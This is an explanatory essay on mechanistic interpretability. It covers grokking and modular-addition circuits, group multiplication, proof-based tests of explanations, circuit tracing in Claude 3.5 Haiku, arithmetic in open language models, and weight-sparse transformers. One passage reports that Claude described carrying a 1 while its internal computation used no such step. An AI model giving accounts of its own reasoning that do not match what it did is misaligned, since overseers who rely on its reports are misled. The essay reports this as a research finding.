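John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has proposed a reason to expect recognisable concepts in systems that nobody designed. The natural abstraction hypothesis begins with a claim about the world, that most details of a system make no difference far away from it. The individual molecules of air in a tyre hardly matter to the driver, who needs to know only the pressure. If X is the full state of a system, S(X) a short summary and Y something far away, then

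P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S(X)).

Someone who knows the summary can predict Y about as well as someone who knows every detail. The hypothesis adds that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries, including the concepts people use. Simon's room temperatures are summaries of this kind, because only a room's average temperature affects the other rooms.

Wentworth and David Lorell have since proved related results for idealised learners. For example, if you know the bias of a coin tossed a thousand times, the first half of the tosses does not help you predict the second, and you can estimate the bias well from either half. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that if another learner makes the same predictions but explains the connection between the halves with different hidden variables, those variables also determine the bias. It does not show that a real network's concepts meet these conditions,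 or where a network would store those concepts.

Evidence from real networks is mixed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared language models trained from different random starting weights, and found that only 1–5% of units consistently responded to the same inputs across models. Superposition could explain part of this low overlap, since two models could store the same feature in different combinations of units. Also in 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared which inputs different networks treat as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with image models, although the two had learned from different kinds of data. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong.

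The six models that Han and colleagues studied were much more alike in which tasks share units. The average correlation between models was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the overlaps ranked in exactly the same order. However, the models were probably trained on much of the same text, and two models can divide tasks among their units in the same way without using the same features.

Experiments on image classifiers pose a clearer problem for the idea that networks learn human concepts. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a classifier labelled a dog as a cat, for example. They labelled each altered photograph with the classifier's wrong answer and trained new networks on the results. Although these labels looked wrong to people, the new networks identified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns added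 to the photographs must therefore carry information about what is in a picture, and different networks can learn to use them. So networks may share features that people don't recognise at all.

Networks that learn the same features may still combine them in different ways. The best evidence on whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm comes from small networks trained on arithmetic.

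## What algorithms have been recovered from small trained networks?

Researchers who study such networks often treat them as compiled programs. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to machine code, the network's architecture to the processor that runs the code, and the activations to the contents of memory. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by the computations its parts carry out, is then a kind of decompilation.

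The analogy gives a good reason to look at the weights. Nobody tests a large program on every input. An engineer instead reads the code, which may be very long but is far shorter than a list of everything the program could do. Nobody can test a network on every possible picture or text either, but its weights are also a finite description of its behaviour. Olah expects understanding them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

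The analogy is weaker for memory. Most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing, and an engineer who knows what a variable stands for can start to understand the instructions that use it. Olah regards finding a network's variables as arguably the central task, and superposition makes this difficult because one unit can help represent several features. A processor also has a manual that defines each instruction, but no one can interpret a single weight without knowing what the activations on either side of it represent. Decompilers also rely on the fixed conventions of compilers, and training has no such conventions.

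In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish a network's architecture from the algorithm it learns, much as a processor is distinct from the program it runs. Some architectures copy the steps of a known algorithm, but training can move the weights to values with no clear relation to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from constructed weights and limit how far training can move them. Researchers studying an ordinary network have only its learned weights to work from.

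### Adding on a circle

The most thoroughly studied example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Modulo 12, 6 + 7 is 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

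For each pair a and b, the network gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it calculates the scores by placing numbers on a circle. It first turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w is 2πk/P, P is the modulus, and k is a whole number called the frequency, which determines how many times the numbers from 0 to P go round the circle. The network then combines the results using two identities from school trigonometry:

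cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The score for c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For 6 + 7 modulo 12 with k = 1, the numbers are 30 degrees apart. The 6 is at 180 degrees, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The 7 is at 210 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the position of 1, at 30 degrees. The right answer scores 1.00, but the number 2 scores 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, which puts neighbouring numbers 150 degrees apart, makes the gap much wider.

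| Answer c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues found these in the weights. A modulus of 113 allows 56 different frequencies, but the weights that turn each number into activations contained only six at appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used only five. The weights from the main 512-unit layer to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along the ten directions those weights use, the activations followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

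Waves like these could still have been a by-product, as the rhythms of the 6502 were. The best evidence against this comes from ablations, which remove part of a network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its error by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the units' activations, the network did worse than if it had treated all answers as equally likely.

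They also tracked how the algorithm formed by measuring, at each stage of training, how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. The circular method took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, so someone who saw only the network's answers would have missed most of it. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

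### How can units that only add do multiplication?

The trigonometric identities involve products of cosines and sines, but each unit only adds its weighted inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that these products appear in the activations, but they did not fully explain how the units produce them.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the algorithm learned by simpler networks, which have one layer of 512 units and no attention (the step in which a transformer passes information between its inputs). The networks were trained to add modulo 23. After training, each unit had a single frequency, w. Its weight from the number j follows cos(wj + φ), and its weight to the answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), where φ is an offset that varies between units. A single unit predicts the answer poorly, but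 units that share a frequency have offsets spread evenly around the circle, so most of their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

The calculation is easiest if the units square their totals instead of replacing negative ones with zero, a simplification that He and colleagues use in their theory. Averaged over all offsets, the score for c is then proportional to

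½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The first term favours the correct answer, a + b. The other two are errors that do not cancel, and they favour a + a and b + b. With every frequency included, the scores for 6 + 7 therefore have a peak at 13 and two false peaks, half as high, at 12 and 14, so the network still outputs 13. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for units that replace negative totals with zero, similar weights with random offsets give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

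He and colleagues also explain why each unit settles on one frequency. The random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one with the best combination of strength and alignment grows fastest and crowds out the rest. The frequency a unit settles on therefore depends on its random starting weights, but its use of waves does not.

Other groups have found similar structures. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which networks represented numbers as points on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in an image generator that is given pictures representing a and b and draws the picture representing their sum.

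### The clock and the pizza

A network can add numbers on a circle in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name "clock" for the method Nanda and colleagues described, because it adds angles. They trained standard transformers to add modulo 59, as well as transformers whose attention they fixed so that both numbers always counted equally, which removed the network's easiest way to multiply.

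The second kind averages the positions of the two numbers instead. On a clock face with 12 numbers, the midpoint of 6 and 7 has the coordinates x = −0.93 and y = −0.25. The numbers 0 and 1 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one such line, so the network only has to work out which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which pairs of units can compute, as in the constructed network for the two-pairs task. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version:

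α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) ÷ √2

For 6 and 7, α is 0.68 and β is 0.35. The point with those coordinates is at 27 degrees, and the nearest number is 1, at 30 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 1 gives exactly the same α and β.

The pizza's scores are approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first falls to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. For instance, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

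Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. If a network uses only the average, a small change to a's position should have the same effect on the scores as the same change to b's. The score for the right answer should also depend on the distance between a and b.

| Measurement | Standard attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of changing a and changing b | 33% | 99% |
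| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91% |

When the researchers kept just one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the clock formula for only about 75%. Varying how far they fixed the attention produced networks on either side of a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods, as well as some that seemed to mix them.

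Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task had numbers arranged in circles, compared with about 6% to 12% of deeper ones. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those cases for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, an old method of identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

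A frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the table for 6 + 7, the three highest scores for k = 1 belong to 0, 1 and 2, while those for k = 5 belong to 1, 6 and 8. Only 1 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number they found in trained networks grew at about that rate in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

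Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then made a more direct challenge in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a clock and a pizza, and examined the totals entering the layer of units. The totals in a clock should lie on a circle, because the clock has already added the angles. In both networks, the totals filled a disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. They confirmed in hundreds of newly trained networks that standard and fixed attention lead to very similar arrangements. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The exception to the disc was a network that receives a and b through separate weights, where each number keeps its own circle.

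This is strong evidence against the original account of how the clock network works, because it comes from the same network. But the differences in the table remain, because they concern how the scores respond to a and b, and two networks can start with the same average and process it differently. McCracken and colleagues themselves compare the clock and the pizza to two implementations of a search algorithm that store their data differently. Whether these count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description has to include, which is an instance of the uniqueness problem.

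Networks can use very different numbers of units to implement the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 using many different learning rules, which turn errors into weight changes. All the rules that led to grokking produced the circular method, and checks ruled out the pizza algorithm. This fits the later findings, since these networks receive a and b through separate weights.

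With a standard training rule, the computation occupied the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first layer. When Sager and colleagues adjusted the rule so that every unit received an equally strong learning signal, the computation spread to the equivalent of 254 units, and accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. An engineer who knew only the algorithm could not have predicted two other differences between the networks. The spread-out networks were more robust to the loss of random units, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been nearly idle.

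### Shuffling five objects

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set with a suitable rule for combining any two members to get another member. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group. Doing two rearrangements in a row gives another rearrangement, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method that would cover every finite group. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement g by a matrix ρ(g), a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

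tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c has the same effect as a and b together. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. A group has several basic representations, and the main network used two. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4×4 matrices. Together these have 1 + 16 = 17 entries, which matches the 17 dimensions, out of a possible 120, of the network's tables for looking up rearrangements. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error by 70%. Networks trained from different starting weights used different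 representations, but Chughtai and colleagues concluded that they all used this algorithm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks trained on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found units that respond to cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 5 to a particular place form a coset, and there are five such cosets, one for each place.

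A network can use cosets to combine rearrangements without multiplying matrices. Suppose it must compute whether doing b and then a moves object 5 to place 2. If b moves object 5 to place 4, this happens exactly when a moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2. A unit can check this by taking the number of the place where b puts object 5 and subtracting the number of the place from which a fills place 2. The difference is 0 if the two places match. Enough of these checks identify the whole rearrangement.

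The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict many of the same measurements. Any quantity that depends only on where object 5 goes can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the 16 entries in the four-by-four matrices. Weights built from cosets would therefore occupy the same dimensions Chughtai and colleagues found, and could produce scores that fit their formula. Chughtai and colleagues' measurements were correct but did not show that the units multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues looked at what individual units respond to and tested their account with interventions. McCracken and colleagues say the result refutes the earlier claim, and think that cosets connect these networks with those that do modular addition.

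Neither account had yet passed a test of whether it was complete.

### Proof as a test of understanding

Jason Gross and colleagues proposed such a test in 2024. A correct explanation of a network should make it possible to prove how accurate the network is with much less work than checking every input. For example, eight tests on each full adder are enough to prove a 32-bit adder correct, but only because the circuit is a chain of full adders.

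Gross and colleagues proved guarantees on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, for example by showing that attention concentrates on the largest number and that the rest of the network then copies it to the output. If the explanation of the mechanism is wrong, the proof will guarantee only a low accuracy, or none.

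They wrote 102 versions of such proofs and found that shorter ones seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. For a given length, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But shorter proofs generally guaranteed less, partly because trained weights contain small irregularities that no explanation covers. If 512 units each have an unexplained error of up to 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total error of 5.12, although random errors of that size would mostly cancel and typically total around 0.2. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the proof had to assume the worst case for these errors.

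Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied the test to pizza networks later that year. Earlier accounts had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of units, but a proof still had to check the layer itself almost case by case. They found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to the wave the network needs. This finding agrees with the evenly spread offsets that He and colleagues describe, and it allowed a proof whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

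Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, applied the same test to the group dispute. Neither earlier explanation was enough to prove anything useful about the networks' accuracy. Their explanation combines parts of both. The weights come from the matrices of a representation, but each unit uses only the matrices' effect on vectors from a small set, and every rearrangement just shuffles that set. Cosets appear because many rearrangements send a given vector to the same vector. For the group of 120 rearrangements, they used this explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for somewhat under half of the trained networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

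A closer look at individual units refuted the first account, and the proofs showed what the first two accounts were missing. The third account is the best supported, but more than half the networks did not get the 95% guarantee, and noise may not be the only reason.

### Taking the weights apart

In all these cases, someone recognised known mathematics in the weights, but the same approach can work in other fields. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks represented these numbers as a spiral. Stretching the spiral shifted all the predicted energies by a constant amount, much like the term for a nucleus's size in the formula physicists have used since 1935. Widening it had an effect like that of the formula's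 term for an imbalance between protons and neutrons.

Kitouni and colleagues point out that the standard method of drawing such pictures can produce waves from data that contain none. They checked that the few dimensions in the picture were enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy. But they knew the physicists' formula before they started, and a researcher who didn't might have learned little from the spiral.

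Parameter decomposition is meant to find a network's mechanisms without that kind of recognition. The first version, introduced by Dan Braun and colleagues in 2025, splits the network's weights into components and adjusts them. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features in two units, shows how this works. These are the weights from each feature to each unit:

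| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Splitting the table into rows gives one component per unit, but an input containing only B then requires both. Splitting it into columns gives three components, and the same input requires only one. The method therefore selects the columns, which are the true features, even though they outnumber the units. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several small networks this way, including some spread over more than one layer.

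The method was slow and sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a more robust version called stochastic parameter decomposition. It uses the simplest possible pieces, each of which reads the activations in one direction and writes its result in one direction. A second, small network learns to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. Training removes random amounts of the pieces predicted not to matter and requires the output to stay the same, so interventions test the decomposition as it is being learned. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted the method to transformers and recovered the expected two-step mechanism from a small transformer trained to continue repeated sequences.

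These results are encouraging, and they come from networks with a known ground truth, the kind of test the 6502 study called for. But the preference for few, simple components is still an assumption about how networks work, and weighting the requirements differently can produce different components. The components are also unlabeled. In a network that adds modulo 113, such a method might isolate the weights that handle frequency 14, but someone would still have to notice that they form a wave and work out why a wave is useful for addition.

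## How far does the method reach in large language models?

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. Addition is also one of the few things they do that researchers can check completely, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Three groups have studied how language models add, and each describes it differently.

### Tracing a calculation

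Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it released in October 2024. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers alternate between attention and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention copies information from one token's position to another, and MLPs process the information at each position using thousands of units. Superposition makes these units hard to interpret one at a time.

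In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a replacement model, that is easier to read than the original. It keeps the original's attention but replaces the MLP units with up to 30 million new ones, called features. The features are trained to reproduce the MLPs' output with as few of them active as possible, about 235 per token in the largest version. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to the word "digital" and another to numbers ending in 6.

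The features don't reproduce the original perfectly. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the replacement is wrong, and they fix the attention at the values it had in the original. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's total input is a simple sum of influences from earlier parts of the calculation:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

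An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, running from the words of the prompt to the next token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only the most important parts. Cutting the features to a tenth typically reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

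### What happens to 36 + 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes and no step that carries a 1. In the first route, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first route narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the second leaves only 95.

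Both routes pass through an intermediate step made up of what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features. One of these responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This step is necessary because a unit that only adds its inputs cannot recognise a sum directly. Suppose a unit responds when its total is above zero, and should do so only when two numbers sum to 5. Its total is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the unit will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

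Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left most of the rough one intact, and the model answered 98, as it would if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are good evidence for two separate routes, but the account isn't precise enough to predict every digit.

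When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found the same two routes in the graph for this longer conversation, so an investigator who relied on the model's explanation would have looked for a carrying step that wasn't there. The paper suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a different way.

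The feature for 6 and 9 also appears in texts that contain no obvious sum. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model therefore reuses a piece of arithmetic much as a programmer reuses a function. However, something else has to recognise that the text calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues don't explain that step.

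### Circles or rules of thumb?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a description closer to the one for small networks. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three openly available models with six to eight billion weights. In all three, the activations for a number *a* are well approximated by a combination of *a* itself and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this arrangement a helix because a line combined with a circle makes the shape of a spiral staircase.

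Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | It is close to 95 |

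Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the last circle, so a little noise makes its answer approximate.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Using the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using an ordinary polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. In GPT-J, they found that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

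They report that they could not find out how those middle layers combine the two helices. This matters because the clock's rival, the pizza method, also produces the position of the sum on a circle. Finding that position in a model is strong evidence that the model uses circles, but much weaker evidence that it uses the clock method.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They examined the units that matter most for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, about 200 in each of its later layers. Many respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to different features of the numbers. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it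 the highest-scoring answer. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

A program matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of heuristic. Removing all the units of one type reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points on average for problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less for other problems. The remaining heuristics presumably made up for some of the loss. Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the model sometimes fails, and found that its heuristics gave the right answer less support in the problems it got wrong. They had expected the model to have too few heuristics for those problems, but it had more on average than for the problems it got right.

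The two groups studied some of the same models, so differences between models can't explain their disagreement. Much of it disappears at the level of a single unit. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as a heuristic or as a detector of one position on the circle that repeats every ten numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with a formula made of waves and straight lines, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The circle account therefore describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristic account describes what individual units do with them.

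Ameisen and colleagues also think the accounts largely agree, and they found evidence for both in Claude. Claude's last-digit route resembles the circle for 10, and its rough route a blurred circle for 100. But some of its features respond to answers that start with 9 or 95, and waves do not describe these well. The lookup table features are also a plausible candidate for the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, though nobody has shown that GPT-J uses such features in the same way.

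The remaining dispute is partly about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with a robust procedure that works for every number. By that standard, GPT-J has no algorithm for addition, because it gets 20% of two-digit sums wrong. But a noisy machine can follow an algorithm and still make mistakes, so the pattern of mistakes would be better evidence than the error rate. If a model used separate circles, for instance, errors of exactly 10 should be common, because the last digit would still be right when the rough estimate was wrong.

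All these experiments used models that read a number such as 36 as one token. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need an additional method for combining digits. So no one has an account of even two-digit addition that covers language models in general.

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

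One reason is that the replacement model is a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a small 18-layer research model. Without corrections, it chose the same next token as the original in only half of their tests, which excluded easy predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features' average error in reproducing the MLPs' output was about 22% on a normalised scale. The corrections make the replacement model match the original on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, almost everything active on the scrambled words was a correction, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

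The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. Given a story about an Aunt Sally that breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the word came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to that place. Earlier research had found the mechanism in small models, in which attention locates the previous "Aunt" and copies the word after it. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified B as the correct answer. Kamath and colleagues extended the method to attention later in 2025. According to a later paper from OpenAI, this made progress but usually did not produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many parts of the attention step.

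Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger replacement models split concepts even more finely. The researchers had to group features by hand to make the diagrams readable, so the two routes for 36 + 59 look simple partly because of how they chose the groups.

Experiments on the original model are meant to catch mistakes, but the researchers hold part of the calculation at chosen values while they change a feature, and within that part the results are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer, such as 98 in place of 95. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of a change in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less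 similar over further layers.

Addition was an unusually favourable case, because researchers could see how every feature responded to all 10,000 problems. Earlier, when they labelled features from ordinary text alone, they wrongly thought the feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. For most of what a language model does, such as deciding whether to refuse a request, researchers have no complete list of cases that would expose a wrong label.

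### Networks trained to be readable

A different approach is to train a network whose parts are easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each unit therefore has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units. Jeff Clune's evolved networks had also become more modular when connections were penalized.

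The networks learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

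The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a layer near the end, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It responds to each opening bracket, averages this response over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw that this method has a flaw, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two in forty tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in ten. A long nested list should therefore make the network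 close only one bracket, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary networks of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted an error that nobody had noticed, which is the kind of evidence Lindsay asked for.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's main parts also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would have been hard to find without a task to single it out.

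To learn about ordinary networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the value representing the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and applied the translated change to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons in Python code had a weaker effect. These are early results from two tasks, and the translators could in principle make the two networks agree even if they work differently.

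*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It tests a sparse network trained on code and two networks trained on short stories, one sparse and one ordinary, with the small language model Pythia-70m for comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse networks could be explained individually, unlike those in the ordinary networks. The paper also counts zero weights as explained, since they do nothing. That is reasonable, but it means that most of the explained weights in a very sparse network are zeros.

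### Is full reverse engineering still a sensible goal?

Supporters of the original goal can cite the bracket circuit, where researchers understood a learned mechanism well enough to break it. Lindsey and colleagues say that the hardest part of explaining a network is often thinking of the right hypothesis. A researcher who already suspects that a model adds by two routes can test for them with simple tools, but few people would have guessed them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also emphasises the practical drawbacks of not understanding AI systems, for instance where the law requires a decision to be explainable.

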